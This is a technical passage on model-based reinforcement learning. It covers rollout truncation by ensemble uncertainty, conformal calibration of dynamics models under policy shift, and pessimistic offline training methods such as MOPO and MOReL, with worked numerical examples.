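2R · [ γ^k · ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k · ε / (1 − γ) ]

where R is the largest reward, ε_π measures how far the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old one's, and ε is the model's one-step error under the new policy. The first term shrinks as k grows, because more of the data then comes from the new policy. The second grows because the model contributes an error at every step.

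Going from k steps to k + 1 lowers the bound only while γ^k · ε_π is larger than ε. With γ = 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if the model error is half the policy change, and 11 steps if it is 90% of the policy change. Janner and colleagues first derived a more cautious version, which assumed that the error under the new policy could be the error on the old data plus 2ε_π. That sum always exceeds ε_π, so the best k was zero, which meant not using the model. They then measured how the error grew as the policy changed, and found slower growth for models trained on more data. This justified some use of the model, although they did not use the formula to set k.

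MBPO learned from fewer real interactions than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free ones. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that short branches greatly reduce the error in predicted reward but can also make the policy shortsighted.

### Stopping where the model is uncertain

A fixed k treats all starting states alike, although a rollout from a familiar state can safely run longer than one that soon leaves the data. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, replaced the fixed length with a threshold on ensemble disagreement. Their method, MACURA, sets the threshold as follows:

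1. Start many rollouts in parallel from real states and record the disagreement at the first step of each.
2. Take the 95% quantile, the value that only 5% of the rollouts exceed.
3. Average this quantile over all rounds so far and multiply it by a tunable factor ξ.

A rollout ends when its disagreement reaches the threshold or after ten steps, whichever comes first. The ten-step limit is necessary because the threshold applies to each step separately, and in the bound behind the method, the possible error grows with every step even if no single step is bad.

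On standard simulated locomotion tasks, MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO and often ended with a better policy than the model-free method it builds on. Truncation doesn't explain all of this gain, because in the main comparison MACURA explored with time-correlated random noise, while MBPO explored without noise. MACURA did much worse on a humanoid task without the correlated noise.

A high ξ let the policy exploit errors in the model, as expected, but a low ξ also made training unstable. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that such strict filtering leaves the agent with too narrow a range of training data.

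Another approach is to correct the rollout instead of ending it. *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a correction computed from recorded transitions at each step. In the linear example, the recorded next state minus the predicted one is exactly −δ, so adding this difference to the prediction removes the error. In general, the correction should work less well as the rollout moves away from the recorded trajectory.

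Engineers usually train dynamics models to minimise one-step errors, then use them to predict many steps ahead. *Plan To Predict* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) instead treats the model as the decision-maker and penalises it for the errors that accumulate along its own rollouts under the current policy. The model therefore learns to favour next states from which its later predictions will be accurate. This improved results on several benchmarks. The risk is that the real environment may lead to the states that the model has learned to avoid.

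### Separating the environment's noise from the model's error

An ensemble's rollouts usually spread out too much, because each draw contains both the environment's noise and the disagreement between networks. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduces a remedy called Infoprop, which takes an ordinary draw from the ensemble and estimates which part is noise that the real environment would also produce.

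For one coordinate, let μ and v be the ensemble's combined mean and noise variance, and let u be the variance between the networks' means. From a draw ŝ, Infoprop computes

K = v / (v + u)

next state = μ + K · (ŝ − μ) + fresh noise with variance (1 − K) · v

For push B, v = 0.024 and u = 0.02, so K ≈ 0.55. A draw of 1.3 cm, 0.3 cm above the mean, shrinks to 1.16 cm, and then fresh noise with a variance of 0.011 is added. Over many draws the total variance is 0.024, which is the variance of the environment's noise alone, whereas ordinary sampling gives 0.044.

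The fresh noise also measures how much information the model has lost about the real outcome. If the networks agreed perfectly, K would be 1 and there would be no fresh noise. Infoprop expresses the loss as an entropy in bits and applies two stopping rules to each state coordinate:

- The loss at a single step exceeds the 99% quantile of the losses on real transitions.
- The total loss since the start exceeds 100 times the 1% quantile.

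With positions rounded to 0.01 cm, push B loses 5.4 bits per step. The networks agree more closely on push A, which loses 4.6 bits per step. If the most precise 1% of predictions lost 3 bits each, the limit would be 300 bits. A rollout could then last 55 steps if it repeated push B, or 64 if it repeated push A, provided that neither push broke the single-step rule.

In a simulated hopping task, Infoprop produced rollouts of up to 100 steps that stayed close to the real distribution, compared with a maximum of 11 steps for MBPO and 10 for MACURA. Policies trained on Infoprop rollouts matched or outperformed MACURA's on the main benchmark tasks. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* tests Infoprop on a small, physical one-wheeled robot learning to race. After 11 minutes of real driving data, the robot's policy substantially outperformed a conventional controller that plans with a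 model.

Infoprop relies on the strong assumption that the networks' errors average out to roughly zero wherever it uses the model. If push B really moves the block 1.2 cm, ten pushes move it 12 cm, but Infoprop predicts 10 cm with a standard deviation of only 0.49 cm. The true distance is more than four standard deviations from the prediction because Infoprop has removed the spread that allowed for this possibility. The stopping rules have to compensate for the missing spread.

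Better rollouts did not always produce better policies. On a humanoid task, training became unstable towards the end even though the model-generated data still matched the real data. On the hopping task, a stricter single-step rule gave the cleanest data but the least stable learning. Frauenknecht and colleagues think the likely cause is overfitting in the network that estimates the value of actions.

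### Stopping rollouts while the model itself is learning

Some models learn by predicting many steps ahead and comparing the whole rollout with a recorded trajectory. Early in training, the later steps of such a rollout are mostly wrong and waste computation. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* compared ensemble disagreement and Monte Carlo dropout as scores for deciding when to stop a rollout.

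After a warm-up phase, the researchers measured the average uncertainty of predictions two steps ahead and fixed that value as the threshold. In later training, from the fourth step onwards, each batch's rollouts stopped as soon as their average uncertainty reached the threshold, or at 32 steps if it never did. The rollouts became longer as the model improved, without a schedule set by hand.

The table shows the ensemble results on about 6 million transitions from a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers reimplemented RWM-U, an existing method. Errors are root mean squared errors on normalised states, averaged over three runs.

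| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| RWM-U | 0.321 | 0.419 | 4,800 |
| Always 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Stopped by ensemble disagreement | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The adaptive rule used 72% fewer rollout steps than fixed 32-step training. Fixed 8-step rollouts, which need no uncertainty estimate, used 66% fewer and had the lowest error over 32 steps. The adaptive rule's advantage is clearest over 160 steps.

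Dropout worked less well than the ensemble. Training rollouts mostly stayed at the four-step minimum at dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.4, and clearly lengthened only at 0.8. The researchers therefore preferred the ensemble, which has no dropout rate to tune.

### Latent rollouts that drift towards the familiar

All these stopping rules rely on disagreement being high when a rollout has gone wrong. This often holds in models of physical states, because errors push the rollout into states unlike the training data, where the networks disagree. Berger and colleagues tested whether it also holds for the latent models of the Dreamer family, which includes DreamerV3.

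They trained agents on four simulated control tasks (swinging up a pole, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move), with five random seeds per task and a million environment steps per run. They tested two versions of the latent model, one with continuous and one with categorical variables. For each version, an ensemble of five networks learned to predict the next latent state, and the disagreement among their predictions served as the uncertainty score.

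To measure the real error, the researchers added a decoder that turns latent states into body positions. Adding the decoder had a negligible effect on the agents' performance. They let the policy act for 50 steps inside the model, replayed the same actions in the simulator from the same starting point, and compared the positions. For each run, they took the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and ran ten rollouts from each.

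From familiar starting states, the error grew throughout the rollout while disagreement stayed low and flat. From unfamiliar states, disagreement started high and quickly fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the error kept growing. Disagreement would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because the researchers had picked the unfamiliar states for their high disagreement. But that does not explain why disagreement stayed low from familiar states as the error grew. When the model received a real image at every step, its predictions from familiar states stayed accurate, so the decoder was not the main source of error.

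The models also systematically predicted higher rewards than the same actions produced in the simulator, over 1,000 random starting states per run. Most of the training data came from policies that were improving at the task, so the regions the data covers best may also have higher rewards.

Berger and colleagues explain these results by an attractor effect, in which the latent model pulls rollouts towards regions well represented in its training data, whether or not the real system would go there. Their evidence for this is partly qualitative. For the best run on each task, they projected the latent states onto two dimensions and drew the model's typical movements as arrows. Rollouts from unfamiliar states joined the main flow of arrows, whereas a rollout from an ensemble that predicts physical states became unstable. The projection can hide movement in other dimensions, and the researchers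 call these findings observations rather than definitive results. The mismatch between disagreement and error does not depend on the projection.

A linear example shows how such a mismatch can arise. Suppose the real system stays 10 units from the centre of the familiar region, but the five networks multiply the distance by 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 at each step. A rollout that follows their average is 5 units from the centre after one step, 2.5 after two and 0.31 after five. The standard deviation between the networks' next predictions is 0.07 times the current distance, so it falls from 0.71 to 0.02 while the gap between the rollout and the real system grows from 0 to 9.7.

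In this example, the low disagreement at the fifth step reflects the one-step error there reasonably well. If the real system were also at 0.31, the next prediction would be off by only 0.16. The large error comes from the second bracket in the earlier equation, which is the gap the rollout has already built up.

### Obstacles that disappear from imagined driving

A rollout can also lose a single important detail while the rest of the scene remains plausible. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a similar latent model in a driving simulator. The posterior is the latent state after the model has received the current camera image, and the prior is the state it predicts without that image. A planner has only the prior for future steps.

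The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to detect an obstacle from the latent state. They then applied it to 100 driving sequences with an obstacle and 100 without.

| Latent state | AUROC of the obstacle probe |
|---|---|
| With the current image | 0.85 |
| 1 imagined step | 0.79 |
| 5 imagined steps | 0.77 |
| 10 imagined steps | 0.74 |
| 15 imagined steps | 0.71 |

The difference between the probe's average scores for the two groups fell by 57% over the 15 steps, with the largest single drop at the first step. Disagreement among the five networks did not separate the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15, about chance level. It would have separated them if it had increased as the networks lost information about an obstacle, so the networks probably all lost that information in the same way.

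When the car received the obstacles' coordinates directly from the simulator, it avoided all 28. In a test without the coordinates, it avoided none of 9. The comparison is hard to interpret because the researchers removed six aids at once, including some that steered the car.

The study covers one trained model. Kwon and colleagues also trained the probe on states with images, so part of its decline may come from applying it to imagined states, which it was not trained on. They argue that a simple mismatch between the two kinds of state would cause one drop at the first step, not a steady decline. But the mismatch could grow with each imagined step, and they suggest training a probe on imagined states as the proper test.

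### From a step to a trajectory

Strong disagreement between the networks in an ensemble at any step is a good reason to distrust the rest of a rollout, because every later state depends on a prediction that the training data did not determine. Low disagreement is weaker evidence that the rollout is accurate. Unless the networks share a mistake, it suggests that the next prediction is accurate for the state the rollout has reached, but the real system may be in a different state by then.

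Running totals partly solve this problem. Infoprop sums information loss over the steps of a rollout, and the Lucid World Model multiplies trust across them. Both totals still reflect earlier doubtful steps, so they could flag a rollout that began in an unfamiliar state and drifted back to familiar ones. They would help less with Berger and colleagues' rollouts from familiar states, where disagreement was low throughout. There, a running total would change at a steady rate and mainly limit the rollout's length.

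A total of one-step scores also leaves out how much the environment enlarges or shrinks existing errors. The same scores would give the same total on the dished and domed tables, though the gap after 20 steps is 0.2 cm on the dished table and 18.7 cm on the domed one. If no real step can stretch a gap by more than a factor L, and every one-step error is at most ε, then the gap after H steps is at most ε · (1 + L + … + L^(H−1)). But an estimate of L from the learned model may be badly wrong. In the attractor example, the networks shrink gaps by about half at each step, while the real system does not shrink them at all.

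Berger and colleagues checked the predictions directly by carrying out the imagined actions for real and measuring the gap between predicted and actual outcomes at each step. This check requires real interactions, and its result applies only to the policy and starting states tested.

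## Calibrating predictions for the policy that will be used

Comparing predictions with real outcomes also lets an engineer correct a model's confidence estimates without changing its predictions. The correction is valid for the mix of states and actions in the data used to fit it, so the engineer has to update it when the policy changes.

### Calibrated under which distribution

A model is calibrated if the events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) defines calibration for states, actions and outcomes drawn from a particular distribution, so a model can be calibrated under one distribution and not under another.

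Suppose a model gives every push an 80% chance of reaching the target. In the logged data, 80% of the pushes are gentle and succeed 90% of the time, while 20% are forceful and succeed 40% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, so the model is calibrated on the logged data. A robot that always pushes forcefully succeeds 40% of the time, but the model still predicts 80%. A sharper model that predicted 90% for gentle pushes and 40% for forceful ones would stay calibrated under any mix of the two.

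Malik and colleagues recalibrated learned dynamics models by training a small function to convert predicted probabilities into the frequencies observed on held-out transitions. If outcomes fall below the model's predicted 90th percentile only 75% of the time, the function turns 0.90 into 0.75. The agent acts with the corrected model, adds the new transitions to its data, retrains both the model and the correction, and repeats. The correction is therefore updated as the policy changes, but it is always one round behind and also reflects data from all earlier policies.

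On a simulated running task, Chua and colleagues' planner with this correction came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, using half as much data as the previous leading method. In a stock-ordering task based on supermarket sales, the correction reduced the total of wasted and missing goods from 20,506 to 16,793 units. Orders did not affect demand in that test, so it did not involve a policy shift.

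### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's prediction into a set of outcomes with a guaranteed coverage. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the simplest version, split conformal prediction:

1. Train the model on one part of the log and keep the rest for calibration.
2. For each of the n calibration transitions, compute the residual, which is the distance between the predicted and actual outcomes.
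3. Sort the residuals and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the acceptable miss rate. This residual is the radius.
4. For a new state and action, output every outcome within that radius of the prediction.

In an example with ten calibration pushes, eight are gentle, with residuals of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8 cm, and two are forceful, with residuals of 1.5 and 2.0 cm. For 70% coverage, the position among the sorted residuals is 0.7 × 11 = 7.7, which rounds up to 8, so the radius is 0.8 cm. For 90% coverage, the position is 10 and the radius is 2.0 cm.

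The guarantee assumes that the new push comes from the same process as the calibration pushes. The new push's residual is then equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the smallest eight with probability 8/11, or 73%. This holds however accurate the model is, though a poor model has larger residuals and therefore larger prediction sets.

Suppose a new policy pushes forcefully 60% of the time. In the calibration data, a radius of 0.8 cm covers every gentle push and no forceful one. If the same holds under the new policy, the 70% sets will cover only 40% of its outcomes.

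### Weighting the residuals

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects for such a change by weighting each residual by the density ratio. Gentle pushes make up 80% of the log but 40% of the new policy's actions, so their residuals get a weight of 0.5. Forceful pushes rise from 20% to 60%, so their residuals get a weight of 3.

The new push also has a weight, which is 3 if the push is forceful. Nobody knows its residual yet, so the method treats it as infinite. For a forceful push, the weights add up to 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 3 + 3 = 13.

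| Residual | Weight | Share of total | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.8 cm (eight gentle pushes) | 4 | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| 1.5 cm | 3 | 23.1% | 53.8% |
| 2.0 cm | 3 | 23.1% | 76.9% |
| Infinite (the new push) | 3 | 23.1% | 100% |

The radius is the smallest residual at which the cumulative share reaches the target. It rises from 0.8 to 2.0 cm for 70% coverage and from 2.0 cm to infinity for 90% coverage, so the 90% set contains every possible outcome.

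The radius is infinite whenever the new push's share of the total weight exceeds α, which means there is too little calibration data to support the requested coverage. For a forceful push at 90% coverage, the radius is finite only if the calibration weights total at least 27. This requires about 27 calibration pushes, because the average weight is 1.

The weighting works because it weights each of the 11 residuals in proportion to how likely it would be to belong to the new push if someone shuffled them and hid which one was new. If all the pushes came from the log, each residual would be equally likely to be the new one. Because the new push comes from the new policy, a forceful push's residual is six times as likely to be the new one as a gentle push's.

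A common rule of thumb for the loss of information is the effective sample size:

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size here is 10² / (8 × 0.25 + 2 × 9) = 5, so the ten weighted residuals carry about as much information as five unweighted ones.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. After an artificial shift in the inputs, ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of outcomes across 5,000 random splits of the data, and weighted intervals covered 90.8%. Weighting made coverage vary more from split to split because it reduced the effective sample size.

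### What inaccurate weights cost

An agent often has to estimate the density ratio. Mittal and Gupta derive how much coverage it can lose as a result. Their main assumption is a shared mechanism, meaning that the same state and action lead to the same distribution of outcomes under both policies. Let Q be the distribution of states and actions under the deployment policy, w the true weights and ŵ the estimated ones. The estimated weights would be exactly right for some other distribution, Q̂. Then

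coverage ≥ 1 − α − TV(Q, Q̂) ≥ 1 − α − E| w − ŵ |

where TV is the total variation distance and the average is over the logged data. The proof of the first inequality is short. The sets cover at least 1 − α of outcomes under Q̂, and moving from Q̂ to Q can change the probability of any event, including coverage, by at most TV.

Suppose the agent estimates the weights as 0.75 and 2 instead of 0.5 and 3. The estimates would be correct for a policy that pushes forcefully 40% of the time, but the actual policy does so 60% of the time. The total variation distance is 0.2, so 90% sets are guaranteed to cover at least 70%. The second bound guarantees only 50%, because the average weight error is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4.

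To estimate the weights, Mittal and Gupta train a classifier to tell the new policy's states and actions from the logged ones. If it sees equal numbers of each and gives an input a probability h of coming from the new policy, the estimated weight is

ŵ = h / (1 − h)

For a forceful push, the correct h is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, which gives a weight of 3. For a gentle push, h is 1/3 and the weight is 0.5. The classifier needs a sample of the states that the new policy reaches, but not the outcomes of the new actions. Beyond the first step, the agent has to get that sample by running the policy or trusting simulated rollouts.

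Mittal and Gupta also bound the weight error in terms of the classifier's error. If Δ is the classifier's excess log loss over the best possible classifier, and training keeps h between γ and 1 − γ, the average weight error is at most √(2Δ) / γ.

### The test on 192 robot transitions

In the robot-arm test described earlier, the world model received two camera frames and the arm's movements. The 192 transitions came from 15 episodes in which the arm picked up, pushed or folded objects. The residual was the root mean squared error between the predicted and observed features of the next frame.

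Mittal and Gupta ranked the transitions by the size of the arm's movement and gave each a score g, from −1 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. They drew calibration data with probability proportional to exp(−λg), so small movements were more likely, and test data with probability proportional to exp(λg), so large movements were more likely. At λ = 1.5, the strongest shift, the true weights ranged from 0.05 to 20. Each run used 500 calibration draws and 10,000 test draws, and the table gives the average coverage of nominal 90% sets over 50 runs.

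| λ | Unweighted | True weights | Learned weights | Learned weights, capped at 5 | Effective sample size (learned weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

At the strongest shift, the learned weights corresponded to a distribution within 0.9% of the true one in total variation, which guarantees at least 89.1% coverage. The bound based on the classifier's error guarantees only 66.5%. Restoring coverage increased the average radius of the prediction sets from 0.94 without weights to 1.28 with them, close to the largest residual in the whole pool, 1.46.

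Engineers often clip (cap) large weights so that a few transitions do not dominate. At λ = 1.5, a cap of 5 raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125, but it raised the total variation distance from 0.9% to 18.7%, and coverage fell to 83.8%. The cap in effect calibrated the model for a policy that makes fewer large movements than the real one.

The reported confidence intervals imply that coverage varied around these averages from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points at the strongest shift and about 1.5 with no shift. A robot has only one calibration sample, so its 90% sets could easily cover only 86%. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) addresses this by aiming for higher coverage than required, so that the guarantee holds with high probability for the sample drawn. It also gives a way to choose a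 cap on the weights without losing the guarantee.

### What reweighting cannot repair

The calibration and test samples came from one fixed pool and could share transitions, so the experiment does not measure coverage in new situations. Estimating the weights was also easy, because the true weights depended on a single number, the movement score, which the classifier received as its input. A real change of policy could alter the images and all seven numbers that describe each arm movement.

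Like any method that uses the density ratio, this one also needs overlap between the logged actions and the new policy's actions. Its guarantee covers only one step at a time. If the prediction sets for 15 successive steps each had 90% coverage and their misses were independent, all 15 would contain the true outcome only 21% of the time. An engineer can instead treat each rollout as a single case and use its largest error as the residual. But then the calibration sample has only one residual per rollout, and the weights are density ratios for whole trajectories, which are much larger.

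Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, calibrate a different long-range prediction, the probability that a camera-driven car will stay on the track for a given number of frames. A world model predicts the coming images, and a second network, the evaluator, classifies them as safe or unsafe. As prediction errors build up, the images look less like those the evaluator was trained on, and the evaluator's probabilities lose their calibration. They therefore adapt the evaluator to the predicted images during operation, without new labels. This kept accuracy high and substantially reduced false positives under distribution shift.

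Confounding breaks the shared-mechanism assumption. In the 90/10 FuzzyBear log, a prediction set that contains only the reward 1 covers 90% of the hugs. When the agent hugs every bear, the same set covers 50%, and reweighting by the model's inputs does not change that coverage. A mechanism shift causes a similar failure, because it changes the residuals but not weights based only on states and actions.

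### The action the planner selects

Even correct weights guarantee coverage only on average over the new policy's actions. In the weighted example, the 70% radius is 2.0 cm for gentle pushes too, although no gentle push had a residual above 0.8 cm. For other actions, coverage can fall below the stated level, and a planner may tend to choose those actions.

In the earlier example of 100 equally good actions with independent errors, an interval that extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of each estimate has 90% coverage. On average, the model overrates five of the actions by more than 1.645 standard deviations. The interval for the action the planner picks contains its true value only if the model overrates none of the 100 by that much, which has a probability of 0.95^100, or 0.6%. With ten actions, the probability is 60%.

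*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) studies this problem in settings such as drug discovery, where researchers follow up only the most promising compounds. The remedy is to calibrate on cases that the same selection rule would have chosen. For a planner, these are the actions it would choose, and a log from another policy may contain few of them.

Weighting by the density ratio can also account for a fixed planner, because it gives more weight to the actions the planner favours, including those chosen only because the model overrates them. But the ratio then has to depend on the full state and action. A classifier given only a push's force would assign the same weight to all equally forceful pushes, even though the planner chooses the overrated ones more often.

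Guaranteeing 90% coverage for each individual state and action is unrealistic. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that, when inputs vary continuously and nothing is known about the data's distribution, any method with this guarantee gives intervals of infinite expected length. Dividing the actions into a few groups and calibrating each one separately gives a weaker guarantee. It still holds if the policy changes how often it uses each group, as long as the distribution of pushes within each group stays the same. Each group needs at least nine residuals for a finite 90% radius.

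Another problem arises when the agent uses the calibration results to choose its policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that conformal guarantees hold for a policy fixed in advance, and that using the prediction sets to select a policy invalidates them. Suppose the acceptable failure rate is 10%, and ten candidate policies each fail on 15% of pushes. If a policy passes by failing at most five of 50 test pushes, each candidate has a 22% chance of passing. If the agent tests all ten on separate pushes, the chance that at least one passes is 92%.

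Prinster and colleagues start from a policy known to be safe and limit how much more likely the new policy can make any action than the safe policy does. They raise this limit only as long as the estimated risk, with a safety margin, stays acceptable at every level up to that point. The resulting guarantee accounts for their use of the calibration data to choose the limit.

Calibration can also change the plan, which then changes the data. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) study a car that keeps a safety radius around a pedestrian's predicted path. A smaller radius lets the car drive closer, and the pedestrian may react by walking differently. Their method recalibrates after each round of driving and adds a margin for the next change of plan. If the current radius is 1.5 metres and the new plan can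 shift the pedestrian's path by at most 0.2 metres, the next radius must be at least 1.7 metres. The method requires a known limit on how strongly the pedestrian reacts and an initial policy that is already safe.

### Adjusting after every outcome

Online methods do without weights and adjust the size of the sets as outcomes arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use the rule

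α_{t+1} = α_t + γ (α − err_t)

where α is the target miss rate, α_t is the miss rate used to build the set at step t, and γ is now a step size. The error err_t is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which enlarges the next set. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

After T steps, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

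( max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ ) / (γT)

The long-run coverage guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, including those produced by a new policy, a hidden cause or changed physics. If α_t falls below zero, the prediction set contains every possible outcome, so it cannot miss and α_t rises again. If α_t exceeds one, the set is empty, so it must miss and α_t falls again. Because α_t therefore stays close to the range from zero to one, the long-run miss rate must approach the target rate.

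The guarantee takes effect slowly. Starting from α_1 = 0.1 with γ = 0.005, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps, so the miss rate could still be 28%. After 10,000 steps, the bound is 1.8 points. In practice, the method can adapt much faster. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks, and its coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%. With α_t fixed, coverage strayed far from 90% for several stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

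However, *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that long-run coverage does not guarantee that the sets are reliable at any particular time, or even informative. A method that outputs the set of all possible outcomes nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time has exactly 90% coverage. Similarly, if 10% of a robot's pushes are forceful, its prediction sets could have 90% coverage while missing the outcome of every forceful push.

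A large step size γ lets the sets adapt quickly to a new policy but makes them fluctuate. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that, with a constant step size, the probability of coverage keeps swinging between values near 0 and near 1, even if the data's distribution never changes. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate and the model settles, coverage settles at the target, but the method responds more slowly to later policy changes. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a method that adapts to the size of the shift and has guarantees over shorter periods.

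An online method also adjusts its prediction sets to a new policy only after observing outcomes, so the first forceful pushes happen before the sets have adjusted. Where early misses are harmful, an engineer might set a limit on total misses that applies throughout deployment. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines how much larger the sets must be to stay within such a limit. An obvious approach is to enlarge the sets as the number of misses nears the limit, which makes the predictions less informative.

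## Training a policy inside an uncertain model

Recalibration and online adjustment both rely on outcomes observed after the policy changes, which are unavailable in the offline setting. There, an engineer fits a model to a fixed log and trains a policy on rollouts generated by the model, and the policy takes no real action until training is over. If an online agent exploits an error in its model, it receives less reward than the model predicted, and the new data correct the model. An offline agent collects no new data, so it can keep exploiting the same error throughout training.

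Offline training therefore calls for treating uncertain actions in the opposite way from online training, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. An online agent benefits from optimism, which means raising the estimated value of uncertain actions so that it tries them and learns. Offline, optimism produces a policy that confidently chooses actions on which the log contains little data. Most offline methods use pessimism instead, which lowers those estimates.

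### A reward minus a penalty

In 2020, Yu and colleagues introduced MOPO, which runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm inside the learned model but changes the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u is an uncertainty score for the model's prediction and λ sets the size of the penalty. Under one assumption, the penalised return J_pen(π) is a lower bound on the real return. The argument has three steps:

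1. By the telescoping lemma, the real return equals the discounted sum of r − γg over rollouts in the learned model, where g is the amount by which the model overstates the value of the next state.
2. Real values lie in a limited range, so g is at most a constant c times the distance between the predicted and real next-state distributions. For total variation distance and rewards between −R and R, c = 2R / (1 − γ).
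3. Assume that u(s, a) is at least as large as this distance for every state and action. With λ = γc, the penalty then covers the overstatement at every step.

The penalised return can also fall short of the real one, but by at most 2λ · U(π), where U(π) is the discounted total of u along the policy's imagined rollouts. The policy π̂ with the highest penalised return therefore satisfies, for every other policy π,

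J_real(π̂) ≥ J_real(π) − 2λ · U(π)

If π is the behaviour policy, U should be small, because the model learned from that policy's data. The trained policy should then do at least about as well as the behaviour policy.

All of this depends on the assumption in step 3, which nobody can check from the log. For u, Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, and they acknowledge that this score has no theoretical guarantee. The assumption fails wherever the networks share a mistake. It also fails when a hidden cause has biased them all, a problem that delphic penalties address.

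The theoretical λ is also hard to use. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, λ is 198, so a distance of 0.005 gives a penalty of 0.99, almost the largest possible reward. Yu and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune.

### A penalty that helps and one that hurts

In the tray example, the model predicts a return of 5.49 for a left push and 8.1 for a right push, but the real returns are 5.4 and 3.6. The value of the next state is between 0 and 10, so c = 10 and λ = 9. Suppose the uncertainty score is 0.02 for the left push and 0.5 for the right. The penalised returns are

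left: 5.49 − 9 × 0.02 = 5.31

right: 8.1 − 9 × 0.5 = 3.6

The policy now pushes left and earns 5.4 instead of 3.6. If the networks agreed too closely and the score for pushing right were only 0.1, the penalised return for pushing right would be 7.2. The policy would still push right, and the supposed lower bound would be twice the real return of 3.6.

Now suppose the model is correct that right pushes succeed 90% of the time, but the log contains so few of them that the score is still 0.5. The penalised returns don't change, so the policy pushes left and gives up 2.7. With λ = 5, the penalised returns would be 5.39 for left and 5.6 for right, so the policy would push right. The smaller penalty gains 2.7 if the model is correct and loses 1.8 if right pushes really succeed only 40% of the time, as in the original example. The log and the scores are identical in both cases, so the engineer can't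 use them to determine which λ is better.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* shows the same trade-off on a simulated four-legged robot. A larger λ narrowed the gap between the imagined reward and the reward in the simulator, but also lowered the imagined task reward.

### Halting in unknown regions

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, replace the gradual penalty with a sharp boundary. A state-action pair counts as known only if the total variation distance between the model's prediction and reality is guaranteed to be at most α. The policy trains in a modified model:

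- From a known pair, the model predicts the next state as usual.
- An unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and where every step has a reward of −κ.

No such guarantee is available in practice, so MOReL trains four networks and treats a state-action pair as unknown if any two of the networks' mean predictions differ by more than a tuned threshold.

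Setting κ = R and ignoring errors in the distribution of starting states, the theory gives

J_pess(π) ≤ J_real(π) + 2γRα / (1 − γ)²

J_pess(π) ≥ J_real(π) − 2γRα / (1 − γ)² − [ 2R / (1 − γ) ] · E[ γ^T ]

where J_pess is the return in the modified model and T is the number of steps before the policy first enters the unknown region in the real environment. The first line limits how far the model can overrate a policy. The last term in the second line is the cost of pessimism. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, this term is 73 for a policy that enters the unknown region at step 100, and 1.3 for one that enters at step 500. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can improve much on this dependence on coverage.

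A gradual penalty lets a policy take a few uncertain actions and then return to familiar states, which Yu and colleagues see as a possible advantage over halting. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the halting rule but sets the reward after halting to zero. This deters a policy from triggering a halt only if it could otherwise expect positive rewards.

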